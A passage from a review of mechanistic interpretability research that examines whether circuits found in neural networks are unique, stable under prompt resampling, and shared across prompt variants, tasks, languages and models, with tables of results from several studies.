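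Méloux and colleagues chose small networks because the alternative explanations can be counted only in networks of that size. These networks are tiny even compared with GPT-2 small, and nobody can list all the subgraphs of a language model. Results from the larger networks they tested give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size. But the number of explanations fell when networks learned more tasks, and language models learn many tasks at once. Since these two trends suggest different conclusions about language models, we cannot simply extrapolate from the toy networks.

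Another objection is that many of the 85 circuits may be near-duplicates. An edge that has no effect on the output can be in or out of a faithful circuit, so six such edges would turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. The sparsity requirement excludes only the versions with the most of these edges. Relabelling can similarly increase the number of readings without giving a different explanation of the network. If we call a neuron's high value "off" instead of "on", OR becomes NOR, and we can adjust the next gate to compensate. The two readings of h₁ and h₂, however, are not relabelled versions of each other.

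*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined when equivalent circuits arise, also using small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers and simpler tasks both led to significantly more equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway while the circuits became increasingly redundant. This supports the objection about near-duplicates, since the number of circuits can evidently grow while the number of pathways shrinks.

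The same paper found only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights. Training a network to be sparse may make its circuits smaller without making them unique. However, Gao and colleagues set nearly all of a transformer's weights to zero, which is a much stronger constraint than those penalties, so the result may not apply to their models.

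Another concern is context distortion, in which a subnetwork that computes XOR in isolation may do something else when the rest of the network is active. This weakens the evidence from the 85 circuits more than the evidence from the 159 mappings, because the interchange interventions take place in the complete network.

Finally, one could use size as a tie-breaker and accept only the smallest circuit. The XOR example that Hadad and colleagues used to distinguish four kinds of minimality shows how far this can go. The network has six components (v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0), which make 64 possible circuits, and a circuit is faithful if its components combine to x₂. Counting the circuits that pass each test gives:

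| Requirement | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|
| faithful | 16 |
| faithful, and removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| faithful, and removing any component or combination breaks it | 5 |
| faithful, and no faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

Here the strictest rule leaves only {v₁}, but this is partly luck. If v₆ were another copy of x₂, and a seventh component, also equal to x₂, cancelled it, the network's output would still be x₂, but three one-component circuits would tie. For the output a OR b, {a} and {b} always tie. A unique smallest circuit can also be misleading, because a model may use a longer route when a shorter one would be enough.

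### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in pretrained language models. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied AND and OR edges.) They first found one subgraph R for a task by learning a mask over the edges. Then they searched again with an added penalty for reusing R's edges:

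L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first three terms reward a subgraph that does the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term is the expected number of edges that the new subgraph shares with R, divided by the number of edges in the whole model. Repeating the search yields a series of subgraphs that share as few edges as possible.

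They call their subgraphs sheaves. A sheaf has to perform the task with all other edges set to zero, whereas a circuit may receive average or counterfactual signals from the rest of the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2, they found two sheaves that both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The sheaves have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. As they found more sheaves, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

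These results are probably not near-duplicates. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for one task coexist in normal operation, unlike self-repair, which begins only after an ablation. They argue that we should expect such alternatives because the number of possible subgraphs grows combinatorially with the size of the model.

The paper's own removal test gives some reason to doubt that the sheaves coexist as independent circuits. With the first sheaf removed, the model picked the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet the second sheaf still had 1,193 of its 1,289 edges. If it worked independently inside the normal model, we would expect it to keep producing the right answer. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are crucial, or perhaps other surviving edges interfere with the second sheaf once the first is gone. Either way, the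 second sheaf's success when the rest of the model is set to zero doesn't show that it works independently in the normal model.

The search also has a lot of freedom. Conmy and colleagues had already found that learned masks with zero ablation could improve the score of a model with scrambled weights, which had no trained circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues report a sheaf with only three edges for IOI. It cannot contain the chain that Wang and colleagues described, which needs at least four edges, running from the input to a duplicate-token head, then to an S-inhibition head, then to a name mover, then to the output. A choice between two names is therefore probably too easy a test to show which mechanism the model uses. None of the three edges is indispensable, since the search still found good sheaves after the researchers removed any one of them.

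### Different circuits with a shared core

Chen, Jin and colleagues used a search that favoured finding different edges, but Makou and colleagues did not. They kept the task the same and varied the prompts only in how common their words were in the model's training text.

In their main task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control condition that mixed all four according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 runs).

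In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger than those for common words, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. This at first suggested that the circuits had specialised. The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits (the edges they share as a percentage of all the edges in either). The next column gives the accuracy when the researchers kept only the edges found in all five conditions, as a percentage of the full circuit's accuracy. The last column shows how well the edges found in only one condition worked for the others.

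| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy with edges from all five conditions | Transfer of edges from one condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53.3% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 44.7% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 13.7% | 97.0% |

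Changing the frequency band reduced the overlap between circuits by only 1.3–3.2 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was already present between repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, but circuits from different runs performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

To find out whether the remaining differences had a function, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added those that occurred in just one. If the added edges served, say, only rare words, they should have helped with rare words and not with common ones. The researchers measured

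transfer = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the condition the edges came from

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer of 97% (73.3 / 75.6). The same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. Edges that looked specific to rare words were useful for all words, but they did nothing without the common core.

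In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to all five conditions did not perform as well as the full circuit, but adding the edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the gap. Redundancy probably explains this. If a model has two routes for the same signal, ACDC may keep one in some runs and the other in the rest. Neither route would then appear in every circuit, but one of them may appear in most.

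Another test supports the view that the bands use the same computation. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in a different band. The models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Edges still performed slightly better on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage was statistically significant with resampling ablation but disappeared with zero ablation, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the type of ablation. Its disappearance is weak evidence for that explanation, because zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models almost to nothing, which left little room for any advantage. With mean ablation, transfer in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%, though the difference between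 conditions was again not significant.

### Why coarse tests hide the differences

Source-level evaluation would have hidden much of this, because it also keeps connections that a circuit omits. The 85-point gap between source-level and edge-level accuracy is from Pythia-1.4B, where the edges common to all five conditions reach only about 12% accuracy by themselves. The gap is smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in Pythia-70M.

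The source-level test restores alternative routes that ACDC had removed, so it can fail to distinguish two circuits with different edges. A researcher who uses it may conclude that a small common core is enough on its own, when the core depends on the restored routes.

### Checking that the method can find a real difference

The failure to find separate mechanisms for rare and common words is informative only if the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. To test this, Makou and colleagues built a task with two known ways of producing the answer. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

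They trained ten such transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they disabled either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the last three of the four layers. In six of the seven models, disabling the heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks impaired the memorised answers but not copying. This showed, independently of the circuit search, that the two rules depended on different components.

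In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by an average of 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and their average transfer was −5.6%. The method can therefore detect a clear separation, but it may miss a subtler one. The division between heads and MLP blocks is unusually clean, and natural mechanisms in a pretrained model could share many more components.

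Makou and colleagues also repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a misleading noun between subject and verb. Transfer ranged from 94% to 99%, and edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, as they had been for copying. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own frequency band, by 1.9 points.

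The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. Its circuits don't distinguish between word positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test showing it. The study would also miss specialised features inside heads and MLP blocks, because it treats each head or block as a single component. It could miss very small effects too, because the transfer test reliably detects only differences of at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points. The results support at most "no reliable evidence of different mechanisms", which is a weaker claim than the paper's title, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

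It is also partly unclear what causes the variation. ACDC may be unstable, many subgraphs may pass the same test, or the model itself may have several independent pathways. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two explanations. The third fits their data equally well, but to test it they would need to ablate several of the alternative circuits in the same model.

Their shared core seems to conflict with Chen, Jin and colleagues' nearly separate sheaves, but the two groups used different methods and criteria. Makou and colleagues replaced the signals on removed edges with counterfactual ones, required the circuit to rank the right word above the rest of the vocabulary, and ran ACDC without regard to earlier runs. Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced the signals with zeros, required only a choice between two names, and used a search that favoured edges not found earlier. A deliberate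 search for alternatives can find circuits that ordinary runs miss, so finding the same core across ordinary runs does not prove that it is indispensable.

### What a circuit is if there are many

Realists hold that a circuit is a part of the network that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, as an organ is part of a body. Makou and colleagues' copying task gives them a good argument. ACDC selects edges without considering attention patterns, yet in Pythia-1.4B all 25 heads with the usual attention pattern of an induction head ended up in the core common to every condition. That would be a strange coincidence if these heads were an artefact of the search. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* also supports the realists. Earlier work had seemed to find different circuits in networks trained to add numbers with wrap-around, like hours on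 a clock, but the paper concludes that these networks converge on the same algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures and random seeds.

But a type of head or a solution recurs in these examples, not an exact set of edges. Anyone who thinks one subgraph is the real circuit still has to say which of several working subgraphs it is, and sometimes nothing in the network decides this. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both compute the output, and whichever we call the circuit, the remaining components cancel to zero. The simplicity of {v₁} is a reason to describe the network that way, but the output of the intact network provides no further reason.

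A discovered circuit may be just one of a class of equivalent subgraphs, a view that Makou and colleagues favour. It explains why their circuits had different edges but worked equally well on each other's prompts. It is also a reason to run the search at least three times and keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their data.

It is hard to decide what "equivalent" should mean. If two circuits need only give the same answers on a test set, the class will include both of Chen, Jin and colleagues' sheaves and probably many subgraphs that the model never uses. A stricter definition might also require the same intermediate signals or the same response to interventions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.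 They instead define when two models share an interpretation, and give necessary and sufficient conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are. Their definition compares different models, whereas the circuits here are all in one model. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, raises the same problem for circuits in different models, asking what would have to match before we could say that two models have the "same circuit".

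A pragmatist can avoid the question of which circuit is real by asking whether a circuit helps someone predict or change the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as a reasonable response to their results. Marks and colleagues, for example, made a classifier rely less on gender by ablating features in a circuit, and the edit was useful whether or not another circuit would have worked as well.

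However, two circuits can predict a model's output equally well and still lead researchers to take different actions. In the a OR b example, {a} predicts the output when both components are on, but disabling a does not stop the behaviour. The pragmatist can fairly answer that {a} is a good circuit only for predicting the model, not for controlling it. But researchers must then state what a circuit is for and test it for that purpose, and a test on today's prompts may not cover how someone uses the circuit later.

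Explanatory pluralism is the view that several explanations can be correct at once. The idea is familiar in biology. Makou and colleagues cite the physiologist Denis Noble, who argues from models of heart cells that no single level of description is the one at which causes operate. An explanation in terms of a network's components and one in terms of its individual edges may likewise both be true. A circuit that describes the model's usual route can also be correct alongside a larger one that includes its backups.

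Pluralism works well for explanations that differ in detail or answer different questions, but not for incompatible ones. If one explanation has h₁ computing OR and h₂ computing AND, and another has them the other way round, we cannot accept both, at least if they are meant to describe what each neuron contributes to the output. Pluralists need some way to reject explanations, because otherwise a failure of identifiability would count as a success for pluralism.

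Stricter criteria can rule out some of the competing readings. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, the small XOR network outputs 1. Replacing h₂ with its value for two zeros lowers it from 0.5 to 0 and raises the output to 3. If h₂ computes AND, it was off before and is still off, so the output should stay on. If h₂ computes OR, the replacement switches it off, so the output should switch off too. The output stays on, which rules out the OR reading, although both readings matched the network on every normal input.

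Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria as an option for anyone who considers uniqueness essential, and also point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence. Adding one more test may not leave a single explanation, since all 159 mappings in their experiment had already passed interchange interventions. Even if a criterion does single out one explanation, that explanation may be wrong. Choosing the alphabetically first circuit would guarantee uniqueness, and choosing the smallest nearly does, but a stricter criterion helps us understand the model only if we have some reason to think the explanations it rules out are wrong.

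## How far a circuit carries over to other examples, tasks and models

Researchers usually find a circuit by using a few hundred prompts on one model, then describe it as the model's way of doing a task. But they might find a different circuit with another sample of prompts, the model might use a different mechanism on prompts with a different structure, and another model might have no counterpart to the circuit.

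### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. For an edge e, a prompt x and its counterfactual x′, the effect of patching is

S(e, x, x′) = m(e patched) − m(clean)

The edge's importance for the task is the average of S over all the task's prompts. Researchers estimate this average from a sample of prompts, usually with EAP or EAP-IG, and select edges by their scores.

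Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI and Greater-Than prompts to measure how much each edge's effect varies across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. For EAP's scores, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of variation between them. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But even an error this small can change which edges are selected near the cutoff. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.105 and 0.100, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the circuit has room for only one. If their scores vary independently, the weaker edge has the higher average in about 36% of samples of 100 prompts. A network with 32,000 edges can have many such near-ties.

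Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They ran the search on 100 samples drawn with replacement from the same set of prompts, so each sample repeated some prompts and omitted others. They also generated new sets of prompts and paraphrased existing ones. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. Overlap again means the edges two circuits share as a percentage of all edges in either.

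| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Answers on which circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one set with replacement | 56.1% | 44.0% |
| Generating new sets | 79.0% | 30.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 79.9% | 15.0% |

Oddly, new prompts change the circuit less than resampling the old ones does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. The sets of prompts may also have differed in other ways, since the generated prompts did not come from the original dataset. Paraphrasing covered only two of the three tasks, so its lower error rate is not directly comparable with the others.

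Circuits also changed with the settings of the search. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28. The two circuits differed from the model on 20% and 19% of answers, respectively, but shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6%. For IOI, seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges with little in common, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their differences are little evidence of how much working circuits vary.

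The definition of the counterfactuals also affects the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues made them by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuit in GPT-2 small depended on the strength of the noise.

They recommend rerunning a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap and the variation in the circuit's error. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80%, far above the 56% in their own resampling tests. They also advise testing other search settings and intervention strengths.

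An unstable search does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because the instability may come from having too little data. A larger sample would settle the near-tie between 0.105 and 0.100, though it would not help choose between two interchangeable chains of components. Overlap also counts every edge equally, so it can hide a stable core of strong edges when the weak edges vary.

Some searches do give stable results. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for animacy circuits on three samples of prompts. In all four models, circuits from different samples overlapped by 80–100% and reached the same faithfulness at the same size. The conditions favoured stability, since every prompt followed one template and they had kept only prompts on which the model showed a clear preference.

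### Several mechanisms for one task

An edge's average effect can misrepresent its effect on individual prompts, even when the average is stable. An edge with an effect of 0.4 on half the prompts and none on the rest averages 0.2, which may be enough to include it in the circuit, although its effect isn't 0.2 on any prompt. If the edge had that 0.4 effect on only 5% of prompts and none on the rest, it would average 0.02 and probably be left out.

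Rai and colleagues obtained their single circuit for addition and boxes this way. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit found on boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the single circuit, 28% were also in both of the circuits found on each task separately, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit and 2% were in neither. Across all the two-task mixtures they tried, 88–99% of the edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

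Nobody would mistake addition and boxes for one task. Rai and colleagues therefore asked whether the same thing happens within a single task. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three in IOI), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). Besides IOI, addition and boxes, they used sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. For two variants i and j, they measured the shortfall

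Δ(i→j) = f(C_j on j) − f(C_i on j)

where f is faithfulness and C_i is the circuit found on variant i. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded a margin for noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Comparing variants that differ in one respect, in up to three models, gave 136 pairs.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
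| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are not an estimate of how often tasks in general have several mechanisms. Most of these 101 pairs compare prompts that ask about objects at different positions in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the distance between positions grew.

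The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms, since neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other variant. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. The model may add three numbers using all the components it uses for two, plus others, or it may use a partly different mechanism.

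Some one-way failures could also come from the search. The margin for noise accounts for variation in the test prompts but not for variation in which circuit the search finds, which Méloux and colleagues found to be large. A stricter baseline would compare two circuits found on separate samples of the same variant. If those circuits also sometimes failed to transfer, a second mechanism would not be needed to explain some of the 86 cases.

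### Grouping the examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples first and then finding a circuit for each group. The search method stays the same. Their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every example with a method such as EAP-IG.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
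3. Compress each record, which can have about a million entries, to 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar records.

Rai and colleagues grouped a mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and sequence completion examples for GPT-2 small into seven clusters, none of which contained examples from both tasks. The circuits from the IOI clusters were highly faithful on IOI but scored close to zero on most sequences, and the sequence circuits showed the reverse pattern. When they split the examples at random instead, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

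Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, clustering separated the two variants well. All the IOI examples and 87–99% of the box examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and partly did so in a fifth, but random splits also produced a boundary between variants in two. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, clustering was not consistently better than chance.

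Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses. The sorting assumes that the attribution scores reflect the mechanism, and the result depends on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. In the within-task experiments, they used the number of known variants, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know. Seven clusters for two tasks do not necessarily mean seven mechanisms, so a researcher still has to test each cluster's circuit on the other clusters and work out what distinguishes their examples.

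### Different signals into the same head

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, starts from an attention head that matters for the answer and identifies what makes it attend where it does. They split the head's combined query and key weights into pairs of directions, one for the attending position and one for the position it attends to. A signal is what a single earlier component writes along one of these directions.

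ACC++ ranks the signals by their influence on the head's attention and removes them one at a time, strongest first, recalculating after each removal, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats this for the heads that sent them. It needs no counterfactual prompts, but it does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

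Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the sentence named the recipient first, like the apple sentence, or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording.

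Head 9.9, one of the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, appears in both GPT-2 groups but receives very different signals. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, that signal is unavailable, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A list of the heads involved would not show this difference.

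The labels are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote each label from texts in which the signal was strong. In another check, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a label that fitted those texts reliably better than random ones. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

### Separating different edges from different mechanisms

These results can be reconciled with the finding by Makou and colleagues that circuits with different edges performed the same computation. That study changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts. A model could easily copy rare and common words in the same way and still use different cues for the first and second name in a pair.

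The overlap between circuits cannot settle which explanation is right, because low overlap is compatible with both. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 45% when neither circuit transferred and 54% when both did. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by only about 37%, although their distinctive edges were almost equally useful in every condition. The two studies used different models and search methods, so these percentages are not strictly comparable.

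A transfer test is more informative. Researchers find several circuits for each of two kinds of prompt, then run every circuit on both kinds with only its selected edges kept. If a circuit's performance drops no more on the other kind of prompt than on a new sample of its own kind, the search probably chose its distinctive edges arbitrarily. A much larger drop in both directions suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds.

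Circuits found on two kinds of prompt can each work on the other kind even if they mix two mechanisms, because a circuit that contains both mechanisms works on both kinds of prompt. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit would pass this transfer test. To detect a mixture, researchers can add only the edges specific to one condition to a shared core and see on which prompts the circuit performs better. This method separated the two known rules in Makou and colleagues' control experiment.

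A circuit may also fail to transfer because it lacks an edge that the other prompts need for a minor step, or because the ablation put unsuitable signals into it. Franco and colleagues based their groups on the circuits' structure and signals, so a transfer test between the two name orders would strengthen the case that the model uses separate mechanisms for them.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

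Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replace the measurement of stability with a guarantee. Their method works with any search that returns a list of components or edges:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
3. Keep an edge if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is.
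4. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. This can affect a run only if the run keeps at least one of those examples, and it deletes all of them with probability p^r. The edits can therefore change an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that had more than τ keeps its majority if

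τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

which means that r can be as large as log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit. With p = 0.99 it covers 59, because an edited example rarely survives the deletion. The price is that each run sees very little data: from a dataset of 100 prompts, an average of one would remain.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by any edits within this limit. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that no certified decision loses its majority. With p = 0.6, one edit could lower an edge's share of the votes from 0.96 to 0.56. The edge would still have a majority, but a new run of the whole procedure would abstain and leave it out.

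The method was tested on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. For images, the method searched for a separate circuit for each of 100 classes and set everything outside that circuit to zero. The certified limit was one edit for the image classifier in the table and between 8 and 59 edits for the language tasks. IOI-Hard uses longer prompts than IOI. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of circuit reached and the share of components or edges it needed.

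| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, unusually difficult photographs | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI-Hard with added distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

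The certified circuits were at least as accurate and usually much smaller. Because the software reuses stored scores, 1,000 runs for an image class took only about 2.4 times as long as one. But for the language tasks, Anani and colleagues tried several values of p and τ and reported the best for each test, which favours their method somewhat.

The gains on images also don't show that the circuits are faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On the difficult photographs, the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, whereas circuits that explained the model's behaviour would make most of the same mistakes.

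A stable circuit is not necessarily correct. A search that always returned the same ten edges, whatever the data, would be certified as stable every time. A search that does use the data could also be stable because all the examples share a misleading feature. For example, if every IOI sentence named the recipient first, changing a few sentences would not reveal that a circuit merely copies the first name. Anani and colleagues warn that the guarantees apply only to a given dataset and kind of change, and that a certified circuit may cover only part of the computation.

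Voting can also remove edges that the model uses. If two interchangeable edges each get about half of the votes, the method abstains on both and leaves them out, so the circuit loses their function. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, keeping only the edges common to every condition had a similar effect. A high voting threshold therefore makes the circuit more stable but may leave it incomplete.

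### Recurrence across tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a version of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the colour of one of several objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Interventions also indicated that the circuits go through largely the same process, which is evidence that an algorithm recurred as well as a set of heads. The percentage does not measure how many of the edges between those heads recurred.

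Without evidence of what the shared components do, a high overlap between circuits may mean only that every task needs them. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. They scored the components on each example and defined a task's circuit as those in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They then compared how much a task's accuracy fell when they ablated its own circuit with how much it fell when they ablated the other tasks' circuits.

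| Nodes | Search method | Median share of an example's circuit covered by the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same attention heads and MLP blocks recur in circuits for different examples of a task, but mostly because they appear in circuits regardless of the task. Neurons are specific to a task, but few of them recur across its examples. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so they also failed to combine task specificity with recurrence across examples.

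In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. In one atypical case, ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit for the same task overlapped by 23%. A comparison of circuits across tasks therefore has to use the same method for all of them, and even then part of the overlap may come from the method's bias toward certain components.

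These results do not refute Merullo and colleagues' conclusion. Their 78% figure covers only attention heads, while most of the components shared by Li and Subramani's circuits are MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also had evidence from interventions, and the results show that we need such evidence before concluding that two tasks share an algorithm.

Reuse can also be partial. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues found the IOI circuit operating on variants of the prompt, with some additional input edges. In the paper's own experiments, heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may have been shared because they process the evidence or only because they help produce the answer. The paper concludes that we should not assume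 in advance that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Recurrence across languages, models and training

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals were often specific to a language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages evidently shared part of the mechanism. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between the difference in circuits and the genetic distance between languages. This correlation is suggestive, since four languages make only six pairs.

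Individual heads and edges have no obvious counterparts in other models. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small shares only its number with head 9.9 in Pythia. However, types of head, the way several types connect, or the algorithm can recur across models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found IOI circuits that were consistent in this sense across Pythia models of different sizes. Circuits with a similar overall design can still differ in detail, as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M do in their sensitivity to name order and wording.

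Punzo and colleagues found less agreement for animacy. MLP blocks, especially the first, were important in all four models, but transfer to related tests of animacy varied across datasets and models. They conclude that each model has a circuit for their particular task, not that language models share an animacy circuit.

Training can also change how consistently a model uses its components. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its initial training and found that the circuits for different examples of a task had the most in common within the first 32 billion tokens and gradually less after that. The model's accuracy stayed around chance for most of that time, so the early similarity may reflect general processing that every prompt received before the model could do the tasks.

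## Testing whether a circuit computes a stated algorithm

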